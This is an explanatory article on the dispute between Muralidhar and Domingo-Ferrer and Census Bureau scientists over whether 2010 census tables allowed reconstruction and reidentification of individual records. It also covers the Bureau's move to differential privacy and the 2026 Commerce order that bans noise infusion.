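# Josep Domingo-Ferrer and Krishnamurty Muralidhar on census reconstruction attacks

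## What did the Census Bureau change, and why?

The United States Census Bureau counts the country's residents every ten years. The counts determine how many House seats each state gets. States use them to redraw voting districts, and the federal government uses them to distribute a great deal of money. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data a particular person supplied. Keeping people's answers confidential gets harder as the published counts become more detailed and accurate.

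For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau changed how it keeps people's answers confidential. In 2010 it had relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the locations of similar households before the tables are made. In 2020 it adopted differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the published results, and met that limit by adding random noise to the counts. The Bureau justified the change with an experiment in which its staff used tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct a record for every resident, then tried to put names to the records.

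Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer disputed that justification. Muralidhar is in the business school at the University of Oklahoma, and Domingo-Ferrer is in the computer engineering and mathematics department at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona. Both work on statistical disclosure limitation (called statistical disclosure control in Europe), the methods agencies use to keep published data from revealing individuals. They stated both parts of their objection in the title of a 2023 paper, *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*.

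John Abowd, a labor economist from Cornell, became the Bureau's chief scientist in 2016 and defended the change in several court filings, including *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021). Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist, worked with him at the Bureau and presented the experiment to other researchers. Both have since left the Bureau.

### Tables, microdata and the older protections

Census data can be published as microdata, a file with one record per person and no names, or as tables, which hold only counts, such as the number of women aged 30 to 34 in an area. After the 2010 census, the Bureau published about 150 billion statistics on 308,745,538 people. Many of these statistics were for single blocks, the smallest census areas, which make up larger areas called tracts. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, and some had only one.

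The Bureau restricted microdata much more than tables. As Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, it released microdata only as a 10 percent sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 residents. It published tables for areas as small as a block, because it reasoned that combining people into counts already hid them.

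Agencies can further protect such data in several ways. Coarsening reduces detail, for instance by rounding counts or giving ages in five-year bands. Suppression withholds a figure or a whole table. In 1970 the Bureau suppressed tables that covered fewer than five households. According to Abowd and Hawes (2023), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, the Bureau moved away from suppression for the 1990 census, partly because users disliked the gaps and partly because it had found the protection insufficient.

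Swapping took its place. In 2000 and 2010 the Bureau selected households, favoring those that stood out on thinly populated blocks, and exchanged each one's record with that of a nearby household with the same number of people and the same number of adults. A reader who found a lone 90-year-old in a block's table could not be sure that such a person lived there. Because the paired households matched on both counts, swapping left every block's total population and adult population exactly as recorded. Statisticians call a figure that an agency publishes without alteration an invariant.

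### What differential privacy requires

Differential privacy sets a condition on the procedure that produces the statistics. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and let R be whatever the procedure releases. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

Pr(R ∈ S | D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R ∈ S | D′).

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the release carries no information about anyone. At ε = ln 3, roughly 1.1, no release can be more than three times as likely under one version of the person's record as under the other. A larger ε means weaker protection and more accurate figures. The usual way to meet the condition for a count is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked, bell-like curve that widens as ε shrinks.

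If an agency answers k questions about the same people with budgets ε₁ to ε_k, the privacy guarantee for all the answers together is only ε₁ + … + ε_k. With a budget of ln 2, one person's data can change the probability of any given table by at most a factor of two, but for three such tables together the limit is a factor of eight. An agency that fixes its total budget in advance must divide it among the questions. If it splits a total of 1 equally among a hundred overlapping counts, each gets 0.01 and needs noise a hundred times as large as it would if it had the whole budget.

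Strictly, then, differential privacy is a way to measure, with a budget, how much a given technique for altering data reveals, and the choice of technique is separate. Abowd insisted on this in his *Supplemental Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021), filed in Alabama's lawsuit against the change.

### Three things an attacker might do

Abowd and colleagues show how tables can be combined, using a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident in 2010. One table lists the resident's race as White, another shows one White male aged 25 to 29, and a third shows one person who is not Hispanic. Together, they show that the resident was a non-Hispanic White male aged 25 to 29, a record that appears in none of the tables. Working back from published statistics to the person-level records behind them is called reconstruction, and it does not produce names.

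Suppose an attacker has a commercial address list that shows only one person at that location, a 27-year-old man. The attacker attaches the man's name to the record. If the name is right, the attacker has reidentified him and also learned his race and ethnicity, which the address list lacked. Learning a confidential fact about a known person is called attribute disclosure.

The last two do not always occur together. If two men of that age had lived on the block, both White and non-Hispanic, an attacker could not have told which record belonged to which man but would still have known the race and ethnicity of each. The Bureau also made its tables from the swapped file, so the record might describe a man whose household lived on another block.

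### The experiment on the 2010 census

The national experiment, which Abowd described in an appendix to the July 2021 declaration, went through the same stages. The team used only about 6 billion of the 150 billion statistics. The block tables gave counts by race, by Hispanic origin, and by sex and age (mostly in bands), while the tract tables gave sex by single year of age. Each count constrains the unknown records. If a table shows three women aged 55 to 59 on a block, exactly three of that block's records must have those values. The team wrote the constraints as a system of equations and used commercial optimization software to find a set of records that satisfied them all.

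Out came 308,745,538 records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Thanks to the invariants, every record had the right block and fell on the right side of age 18. The other characteristics were less secure. When the team compared its file with the confidential one, 46% of the records agreed on all five characteristics, and 71% did if an age could be one year out. (A later, fuller version of the experiment scores age in bands and reports a much higher rate.)

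The team then tried to attach names to the rebuilt records, using five commercial consumer databases that the Bureau had acquired around 2010 from Experian, Infogroup, Melissa Data, Targus and VSGI. These listed people's names, addresses, sexes and ages. The team converted each address to its census block. For every rebuilt record, it looked for the first person in the commercial data with the same block, sex and age, and on a second pass it accepted an age that was a year off. This attached a name to 138 million records, or 45% of the population, and an outsider could have done everything up to this point.

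To check the links, the team needed the confidential census file, which the Bureau had. The team counted a link as correct if the file had the same person on the same block, with the same sex, race and ethnicity and an age within one year. About 52 million links met these criteria, which is 38% of the links and 17% of the population.

According to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, Garfinkel gave the same account in a talk, though they count four commercial databases where Abowd lists five. They also report that Garfinkel conceded that an outside attacker would not know which reidentifications were correct. In his declaration, Abowd made the stronger claim that the attacker would have "a high degree of confidence" after minimal extra checking.

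The results by block size support this only in part. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, 72% of the links were right, and on blocks with 10 to 49 residents, 54% were. Block populations were public, so an attacker could have concentrated on these blocks and visited some households to confirm the rate. But about 37 million of the 52 million correct links were on blocks with fifty or more residents, where only about one link in three was right, so any given link was probably wrong.

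A correct link gave the attacker only a person's race and ethnicity, since the attacker already had the name, address, sex and age. Abowd and colleagues answer that race and ethnicity stand in for anything else in the tables, such as whether a child is adopted or a couple is of the same sex, and that many people would mind more if those were revealed. The experiment did not try to reconstruct such household facts.

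### Where the 58% comes from

People also cite a second figure of 179 million people, or 58% of the population, alongside the 17%. The team got it by rerunning the linkage with the names, addresses, sexes and ages from the confidential census file instead of the commercial databases. The rest of the procedure was the same.

| Source of names | Usable outside records | Links made | Links confirmed | Share of links right | Share of population |
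|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial databases, about 2010 | 286,671,152 | 137,709,807 | 52,038,366 | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Confidential census file | 279,179,329 | 238,175,305 | 178,958,726 | 75.1% | 58.0% |

Abowd argues that this "is not cheating", because the team took no race, ethnicity or household structure from the census file for the linkage. The Bureau has long set its protections nearer to the worst case than the best. Other government agencies hold good lists of names and addresses, and the data an attacker can buy today may well be better than what the Bureau acquired around 2010. These are fair reasons for caution, but the 58% applies to a hypothetical outsider whose list agrees with the census, person by person, on who lived where and how old they were. The 17% is what someone with real commercial data could have linked correctly, though they would not have known which links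 were correct.

Both figures match the counts in the *Supplemental Declaration*, which Abowd filed in April 2021, so they accurately report what the Bureau found. The critics mainly dispute whether the figures measure the harm done by publishing the tables.

The Bureau also had an argument that doesn't depend on linking names to records. In the 2010 census, 44% of people were the only ones on their block with their sex and age. The Bureau's rules for microdata required each geographic area to have at least 100,000 residents, so they would not have allowed a file listing every resident by block, sex and age. If anyone could make such a file from the published tables, then in Abowd's view the Bureau had in effect released what its rules forbade. This argument depends on how good the reconstruction is, whatever the correct reidentification rate.

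### The move to differential privacy

A committee of senior Bureau officials made the preliminary decision to use differential privacy on May 10 and 11, 2017, before the Bureau had either percentage. The minutes, which Abowd attached to the declaration, show that the committee approved the linkage to commercial data at the same meeting, as the team's next step. So the committee first acted out of concern about reconstruction. The 17% came out in February 2019, and the committee later judged the success rates of both runs unacceptable for 2020.

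The Bureau also considered a stronger form of swapping and a return to suppressing whole tables. Abowd reports that either one would have badly damaged the quality and availability of the data at the level of protection the Bureau wanted.

The bureau's TopDown Algorithm adds noise to counts at each level of geography from the nation down to the block, then adjusts the results to be whole, non-negative and consistent. The bureau kept three kinds of figure exact: each state's population, the number of housing units on each block, and the number of dormitories, prisons and similar facilities on each block. Block populations were no longer exact, which was a large departure from 2010. Abowd argued that even slight uncertainty about block totals protects the whole data set, because the block is a key identifier in any attempt to attach names to records.

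The strength of the system's privacy guarantee depends on epsilon. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer cite Bureau documents that put it at 19.61 in 2021 and 39.907 in 2022. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, had suggested values such as 0.1 or ln 3. At 19.61, the factor e^ε is about 330 million, so the formal guarantee alone provides very little protection. But it is an upper bound on what any conceivable attack could achieve, and Abowd maintains that a release with a large epsilon can still resist particular attacks well.

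### The 2026 order

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census but will not use it for the next one unless policy changes again. On June 4, 2026, its parent department, the Department of Commerce, issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26). The order makes accuracy a primary objective and bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product, which it defines as adding random values to entries in a dataset. Coarsening becomes the preferred method, with suppression as a last resort.

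This rules out differential privacy at any value of epsilon. A method with no randomness, such as ordinary rounding, gives the same answer every time, so it cannot satisfy the inequality unless it also gives that answer for every possible database. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, noise infusion also covers record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones). The order therefore forbids both record swapping, which the Bureau gave up after 2010, and differential privacy, which replaced it. The remaining methods are close to those the Bureau had before 1990.

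The order will likely reduce the detail in published statistics. The Census Bureau says that coarsening and suppression can reduce what it publishes, especially for small areas and small groups. Wang (2026) reported for NPR, in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, that this may affect new data for redistricting. Within a week, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines objected in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking tools away does not change the underlying trade-off. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) makes a similar case in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). It adds that the order has already delayed the one-year figures from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly household survey, with no new release date.

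The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 census tables remain unchanged. The survey is to move to the permitted methods by 2029. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 and collect public comments before deciding how to protect the actual census product.

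## Can published tables be turned back into the original records?

Abowd relied on a 2003 theorem to argue for differential privacy. He called it "the death knell for public-use detailed tabulations" and for microdata as agencies had traditionally prepared them. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer accept the theorem but think the Bureau overinterpreted it. They say the theorem does not imply that every database can be reconstructed, and that what the Bureau did with the 2010 tables was not reconstruction in the theorem's sense.

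### What Dinur and Nissim proved

The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database in which each of n people has one secret value, 0 or 1. An attacker can choose any group of these people and ask how many have a 1. The database returns an answer that differs from the true count by at most B. Dinur and Nissim asked how large B must be to stop the attacker from working out nearly everyone's value.

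Suppose an attacker asks about every possible group of people and gets answers that are each within B of the true count. If the attacker then finds a list of 0s and 1s whose counts are all within B of the answers, that list is wrong about at most 4B people. To see why, consider the people whose true value is 1 but who have a 0 in the list. The attacker has asked about this exact group. Its true count is its size, and its count in the list is zero. The answer is within B of both, so the group has at most 2B members. The same reasoning applies to the people who wrongly have a 1 in the list. With a thousand people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right. Preventing this requires errors that are a sizable fraction of the number of people, which would ruin most statistics.

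No real attacker could ask so many questions. A hundred people form 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, and asking about every one would take about 40 trillion years at a billion questions a second. Dinur and Nissim also considered an attacker whose number of questions grows only as a power of n, and who uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find a list that fits the answers. With high probability, this attacker still recovers nearly the whole database if the errors are much smaller than √n. The number of 1s in a random group varies by roughly √n, depending on who is in it. This variation carries information about individuals, and much smaller errors don't hide it.

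Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer find the second result reassuring. For a million records, √n is 1,000. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of several hundred thousand, and only a non-negligible share of the answers need errors that large. But many census counts are small. The average inhabited block had about 50 residents in 2010, and √50 is about 7. An error of 7 would matter much more in a block of 50, though 7 is a rough guide at best because the theorem gives only an order of magnitude.

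Their stronger point is that the theorem covers a database that keeps the true records and adds an error to each answer, whereas an agency can alter the records first and compute every answer from the altered file. Even a perfect attack then recovers only the altered file. Dinur and Nissim discuss this arrangement themselves. The Bureau used it for the 2010 census, swapping households before it made the tables.

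Abowd and colleagues agree that their method can at best recover the swapped file. But swapping changed little. When they compared the swapped file with the original on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, 96.4% of records matched. Even on blocks with fewer than ten residents, which the Bureau had favored for swapping, 74% matched. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer do say that altering the records protects people only if the agency alters them adequately. The Bureau never considered the swapped file safe to publish in full.

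### One set of tables, many possible files

In a block with two residents, one table might show a man and a woman, and another might show one White and one Black resident. Two sets of records fit these tables equally well: a White man and a Black woman, or a Black man and a White woman. If the agency also publishes a table of sex by race, only one set fits.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that the Bureau's experiment had this problem on a vast scale. Because only the tract tables give exact ages for most adults, anyone rebuilding the records must distribute those ages among the tract's blocks. In one tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, 13 non-Hispanic Black men aged 25 to 29 lived on nine blocks. According to the tract table, one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. The number of ways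 to assign these ages to the men is

13! / (1! × 7! × 2! × 2! × 1!) = 308,880.

Some of these assignments only swap ages between men on the same block, which gives the same file, but thousands of different files remain. The tract also had 263 non-Hispanic White men in the age band, including 39 who were 25. There are more than 10⁴⁶ ways just to choose which of the 263 were 25.

Muralidhar then made ten such files for all 338 men in the band and attached names to the records in each, using the Bureau's matching rule and an invented list of residents. He found names for 76% to 81% of the records in each file, close to the 77% that the Bureau reported when it used names from the census itself. But on average, only 16% of the records had the same name in two files, and no record had the same name in all ten. Muralidhar concluded that the Bureau had to prove either that its reconstruction was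 unique or that most reconstructions would lead to the same names.

Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) replied for the Bureau in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. They agree that how much the possible reconstructions differ is worth studying, but say that Muralidhar left out important tables. One block table gives single years of age for everyone under 20. Others distinguish 63 combinations of races, where Muralidhar used seven groups. They also object that Muralidhar's example block had 450 residents, nine times the average.

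These corrections do not affect the example of the 13 men, who were all over 20 and reported a single race, so their exact ages remain as uncertain as Muralidhar said. The Bureau's own national results also show that exact ages are hard to recover. In the later version of the experiment, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched the original census file when the team compared ages in bands, but only 46.6% matched on exact age. Jarmin and colleagues reply that an attacker does not need exact ages, because the bands are narrow enough to single people out on a small block.

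The Bureau has a much better case when ages are grouped into bands. Two of the block tables together give the exact number of males and females on every block in each of 38 age bands, which are single years up to 21, then mostly spans of two to five years, and finally 85 and over. Any file that fits the tables must therefore have the right block, sex and age band for everyone, and can be wrong only about race and ethnicity.

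Abowd and colleagues measured how much the files that fit a block's tables can differ. They used optimization software to search for the two most different files that both reproduce the tables, rather than counting all the possible files. If the two are identical, only one file fits. One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, 12 of them Black, four White and none Hispanic. Separate tables of sex by age for each race leave only one possible list of the 16, which includes a White man aged 67 to 69. The rebuilt file gives his age as 68, but the tables narrow it only to that three-year range.

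Nationally, the tables fixed every record in this way on 70% of inhabited blocks. These blocks had 97.2 million residents, only 31% of the population, because they averaged about 22 residents each, while the rest averaged about 114. Across the whole country, any file that fits the tables can differ from the swapped file in at most 20.1% of its records. Adding tables narrows the possibilities. When the team left out two of its 34 tables, the share of fixed blocks fell to 65% and the number of residents on them fell to 82.9 million. The Bureau published 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census, so an attacker who used more of them would do at least as well, and probably better.

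These results answer one of Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's main complaints, that the Bureau did not give the bounds on its reconstruction's accuracy that Dinur and Nissim's definition requires. Bureau staff had presented an earlier version of the results to the agency's scientific advisory committee in September 2022, six months before the journal accepted the critics' paper. An attacker could calculate the bounds from the published tables alone, and so could know which blocks had only one solution. But the attacker would be certain only of what the swapped file contained, and on the smallest blocks about a quarter of that file's records did not match the people who had answered the census there.

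### Did the older methods get a fair test?

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that the Bureau compared swapping and differential privacy on unequal terms. Swapping had to keep the total and voting-age populations exact in more than 6 million blocks, whereas the differentially private system had to keep only state populations exact. As late as 2017, the Bureau had promised exact block counts for 2020, by agreement with the Department of Justice. The critics suggest that swapping might protect people as well as differential privacy does if it didn't have to keep block counts exact. They asked the Bureau to run its reconstruction attack on data protected by each method, with counts kept exact at the same level of geography.

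The 2020 system also kept some housing counts exact, which Bailie, Gong and Meng attribute to operational and data-quality reasons in *A refreshment stirred not shaken* (2026). The contrast still holds for counts of people, and Jarmin and colleagues concede part of the argument. They say so many blocks had only one solution partly because the block totals were exact and partly because the tables were extremely detailed. From exact totals alone, an attacker can learn only how many adults and children live on a block, so the detailed tables must account for the rest.

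The *Journal of Official Statistics* printed an exchange about the older methods alongside the critics' paper. Garfinkel (2023), in *Comment to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023)*, called differential privacy the only realistic choice for the 2020 census. He acknowledged that it has a social drawback, because statisticians have to admit that more useful statistics mean less privacy. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *A Rejoinder to Garfinkel (2023)*, replied that the older methods were still viable and that his article contained misconceptions.

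Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer could find no published results behind the Bureau's claim that stronger swapping would have damaged the data too much when they wrote their original paper. Abowd and colleagues have since supplied some. They took the original 2010 records and moved either 5% or 50% of housing units to another block, another tract or elsewhere in the state. They also ran the 2020 system on the same records, with the settings the Bureau used for its detailed 2020 tables. They made tables from each version, rebuilt the records from those tables and compared them with the originals, with ages grouped into bands.

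| Protection applied to the 2010 records | Rebuilt records that match the original, all blocks | Same, blocks with 1–9 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 91.9% | 74.0% |
| Swapping 5% of housing units | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| Swapping 50% of housing units | 62.6% | 53.0% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 8.0% |

The 5% test protected small blocks less well than the real 2010 swapping because it did not target them. Swapping half of all housing units gave much more protection, but people were still exposed if they were the only ones of their sex and age band on a block and differed from most neighbors in race or ethnicity. On blocks where the 2010 tables had determined every record, an attacker with commercial data who found a match for such a person would still have been right about their race and ethnicity 76% of the time after the 50% swap. Under the 2020 system, the attacker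 would have been right 22% of the time, about as often as by guessing in proportion to the block's makeup. The 50% swap was also far less accurate than the 2020 system on most statistics.

This is strong evidence against the kinds of swapping the Bureau tried, but it is not quite the comparison the critics requested. The article does not state whether the swaps kept block populations exact. If they did, swapping again faced a constraint that the 2020 system did not. The tests also do not include a version of the 2020 system with exact block populations, which would show how much of its advantage comes from dropping that constraint.

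The 2020 system, shown in the last row of the table, alters records before making tables, as Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer recommend, but it alters them far more than swapping did in 2010. It turns its noisy counts into a file of artificial records and makes the published tables from that file, so an attacker who works backward from the tables recovers records that are already altered. Abowd and colleagues found that the file itself matched the original for 36.7% of records, almost exactly the rate for the version rebuilt from the published tables.

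Garfinkel and Abowd had earlier published a small made-up example in which a reader could solve for the records even though some figures were suppressed. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer object that proper suppression would have prevented this, because an agency has to withhold the small counts and enough others that nobody can recover the small ones by subtraction. Jarmin and colleagues call the argument false because the 2010 tables had no suppression, but Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer were discussing the made-up example.

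The practical objection to suppression is that it removes too much data. Abowd and colleagues adapted the rules from the 1980 census, which withhold small counts and whole tables but don't prevent withheld counts from being recovered by subtraction. Applied to the 2010 redistricting data, these rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables, and states could not have drawn new districts from what was left. Rules that also guarded against subtraction would have removed still more. Since the 2026 order rules out noise and swapping, any new plan to protect block tables will have to accept this loss or publish less detail.

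### What an epsilon of 19.61 means

According to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, the Bureau began with a privacy budget of 4.5 and raised it to 10.2 before it reached 19.61. To show how weak they consider a guarantee of 19.61, they compare it with randomized response, a survey method from 1965. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability p and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Any given answer is then p/(1 − p) times as likely from someone for whom it is true as from someone for whom it is false. Setting this ratio equal to e^ε gives

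p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

For ε = 19.61, they correctly calculate that p is 0.99999999696, which means about one false answer in 330 million, or one person in the whole country. They make the same point with Laplace noise. If a single count received the whole budget, then more than 99.99% of the time the noise would be smaller than one half and rounding to the nearest whole number would remove it.

But both calculations apply the entire budget to one question, while the Bureau divided its budget among many tables and several levels of geography. If it had split 19.61 evenly among a hundred overlapping counts, each would have received about 0.2. The equivalent survey would get a truthful answer only 55% of the time, and the Laplace noise would move each count up or down by about 5 on average. The total budget doesn't describe the noise in any one published count, but it is still a legitimate reason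 for concern, because an attacker who combined all hundred counts could in principle learn as much as the full budget allows.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also rely on this division when they discuss accuracy. They cite a *New York Times* report that the 2020 census placed 14 people on a Chicago block that is entirely a bend in the river, and a Cornell analysis of New York State in which 6.1% of blocks had people living in households but no occupied homes. They blame such results on splitting the budget and on the adjustments that make the counts whole and consistent. Noise that vanished on rounding is unlikely to have produced these results or to have cut the match between rebuilt and original records from 92% to 37%.

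The critics also argue that differential privacy, properly applied, adds more noise than is needed to prevent reconstruction. If an attacker asks n overlapping questions, each gets 1/n of the privacy budget, so Laplace noise grows in proportion to n, well beyond the √n in Dinur and Nissim's theorem. This is correct for Laplace noise if the budgets for each question are simply added up. By 2021, however, the Bureau had switched to Gaussian noise and a different way of accounting for the budget. With both changes, the noise needed for n questions grows only as √n, the same rate as in the theorem.

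## Does a reconstructed record identify a person?

Even a perfectly rebuilt census file identifies nobody until an attacker links it correctly to a list of names. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that the Bureau used success at rebuilding records to measure success at identifying people, and so exaggerated the danger. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) had already separated the two, defining one rate for records rebuilt correctly and another, always below 100%, for correctly rebuilt records matched to the right person. If both rates were 50%, an attacker would identify only a quarter of the population.

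### Ten men aged 44

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer imagine a block whose reconstructed records include ten men aged 44, all White and non-Hispanic. The attacker has a commercial list with the men's names, addresses, ages and sex, but not their race or ethnicity. However the attacker pairs names with records, every man gets the right race and ethnicity, and the Bureau would count all ten links as confirmed. But the records are interchangeable, so there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to pair them with the names, and neither file contains information that would show which is correct. The chance that a given man is paired with his own record is one in ten.

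They then add another census variable, each person's relationship to the householder, which can take 17 values. Suppose each of the ten men gave a different answer and the commercial list doesn't include relationships. The attacker still gets every man's race right but gets the relationship right only one time in ten. The extra variable reveals mistakes in the pairing that were already there but didn't affect the result for race.

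In the last version of their example, each of the ten men has a different combination of race and ethnicity, and the commercial list gives names, addresses, race and ethnicity but no age or sex. Each combination occurs once in each file, so every link is right and the attacker learns that each person is a man of 44. Both reconstruction and reidentification succeed completely. Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar conclude that reconstruction is easier when people are alike in the facts the attacker wants to learn, and that reidentification is easier when they differ in the facts used for linking. Neighbors are often of the same race, so the two researchers expect the version with ten identical men to be closer to reality than this one, and the Bureau's rates to be inflated.

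The rule is sound, but it is less reassuring than Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar suggest. The Bureau linked records on sex and age, so the relevant variety is in those two variables, and 44% of people were the only ones on their block with their combination of sex and age. Many of these people were the same race as their neighbors. Under the rule, an attacker with an accurate list of names should be able to find their records and get their race right. Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar themselves write that anyone who is unique at the smallest published level of geography is at risk of reidentification.

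Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar also propose a better test, in which the attacker already knows everything in the record, including race and relationship, and tries to link each record to exactly one person. This measures how many people have unique records, but not what an attacker would learn. In the example with different relationships, Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar put the chance of a correct link at one in ten. An attacker in the proposed test would link all ten men correctly, but would learn nothing new about any of them.

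### Learning a fact without finding the record

The attacker does learn something true about each of the ten identical men. Whether the Bureau may allow this depends partly on what the law means when it bars publications from which "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can "be identified". The ten records are safe if the law forbids revealing which record a man supplied, but not if it forbids revealing what he answered. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer read it the first way, and treat a count of one as the danger sign.

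Jarmin and colleagues give a contrary example, in which a dataset shows that all ten Asian Hispanic men aged 43 in a zip code have cancer. They call this a breach of the men's confidentiality, although the ten records are as interchangeable as those of the ten White men. Cancer is more sensitive than race, but they also note that the law generally protects every answer, however harmless it may look.

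But Bureau authors do not count every correct guess as a breach. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of the 20,463 residents in 2020 were White. Anyone who knows that a woman lives there can guess that she is White with 96.7% confidence, and could do so just as well if she had never returned her census form. They call this a statistical inference, which published data are supposed to allow. The example of the ten White men is harder to classify and falls between this case and the cancer case. If everyone else on the block is White too, the guess about any one of them hardly depends on his own answer.

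The Bureau's earlier practice was closer to the critics' reading. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, the Bureau's protections from 1970 to 2010 aimed to stop outsiders from working out who had given a particular answer, and there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues consider arguments from the lack of documented cases weak, because someone exploiting a breach has no reason to report it and the Bureau's policy is generally not to confirm whether a suspected breach is real.

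### How much would chance achieve?

Abowd called the results of the Bureau's experiment "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles, a population historian at the University of Minnesota, and David Van Riper examined how many of the matches chance alone would have produced.

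*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis 2022) describes their simulation. They created 10,000 imaginary blocks, drawing the size of each block and the age and sex of each resident from the national distributions. Then they drew a new set of ages and sexes for every block, to stand in for a reconstruction that uses no block tables. They assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, because on average 78% of people belong to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block. On average, 41% of the random records matched on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Francis compares this with 45%, but that is the share of the population to whom the Bureau attached a name from commercial data. The better comparison is with the 46% of rebuilt records that matched the confidential file on all five characteristics, though the gap is small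 either way.

Abowd and colleagues object that the simulation let one resident match several random records. If a block has one 30-year-old woman and the random draw produces three, only one of the three should count as a match. Their own procedure removes each record from both files once it has matched.

The odds of a chance match also depend heavily on the size of the block. Among a thousand residents, nearly every combination of sex and age occurs, so a random record will almost always match someone. On a block with fewer than ten residents, a random sex and exact age would match someone at most about 6% of the time. The Bureau's reconstructed records matched on all five characteristics 30% of the time on blocks that small, and 63% of the time on blocks of a thousand or more. Luck may therefore account for a good part of the 46% national match rate, but it cannot explain the results on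 the smallest blocks, where the tables gave real information about the residents.

Francis, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, skipped reconstruction and guessed that each adult belonged to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block, which requires only an address. Francis made the guesses from a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new system, and checked them against the tables published after the 2010 census. Francis left out blocks where the largest group had fewer than five people. The remaining guesses covered 98% of the population and were right 75% of the time on average. The Bureau's attack was also right 75% of the time but covered only 85% of the population, even though it used names, ages and sexes from the census itself. For 11% of people, the guess was virtually certain because everyone on the block belonged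 to the same racial and ethnic group.

Francis thinks guesses like these do not violate privacy, which would mean the Bureau's experiment counted a great many harmless inferences as successful attacks. If they do violate privacy, the new system does not prevent them. Francis quotes a Bureau handbook that says the 2020 system "permits accurate inferences based on aggregate statistical information about groups". The argument covers only race and ethnicity, and Francis allows that a real threat may exist. In Francis's view, the Bureau needed to show reidentification that revealed substantially more than the tables were meant to reveal.

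### People who differ from their neighbors

Abowd and colleagues try to show this. They concede that, across the whole population, guessing that a person belongs to the largest racial group on their block does about as well as their attack, but they focus on people for whom that guess is wrong. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, who is the only woman there aged 30 to 34, the guess is right for the nine and always wrong for her. The rebuilt file has a record for an Asian woman aged 30 to 34, and an attacker who knows her name, address and age can link it to her. Had she not answered the census, the tables would have shown no woman of that age on the block, so the attacker would have had no record to link to her.

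The team counted people like her on the blocks nationwide where the census tables allow only one reconstruction. The table shows how often inferences about race and ethnicity were right.

| Basis of the inference | Everyone, commercial names | Everyone, census names | People like her, commercial names | People like her, census names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
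| The swapped census file itself | 48.5% | 85.3% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Largest group on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's makeup | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The article's abstract reports that an attacker can infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy, but 3.4 million is the size of the group, not the number exposed. Using names from the census, the team linked 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 2.3 million, or 0.7% of the national population. Swapping had protected most of the rest, because the swapped file no longer had anyone of their sex and age band on their block. Using commercial names, the team linked 587,000 people and made correct inferences for 560,000.

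An outsider would probably have been right less than 95% of the time. The team used the confidential file to pick out people who differed from their neighbors, and in the commercial run it kept only those whose block was correct in the commercial data. Without that file, a real attacker could not have discarded the outdated addresses. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band.

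The guesses in the table also ignore surnames, which can be a strong clue to someone's race or ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues consider this fair because their attack ignores surnames too. But surnames could improve a guess that is right 20% of the time much more than an attack that is already right 95% of the time, so the true advantage of the rebuilt records is likely smaller than it appears in the table.

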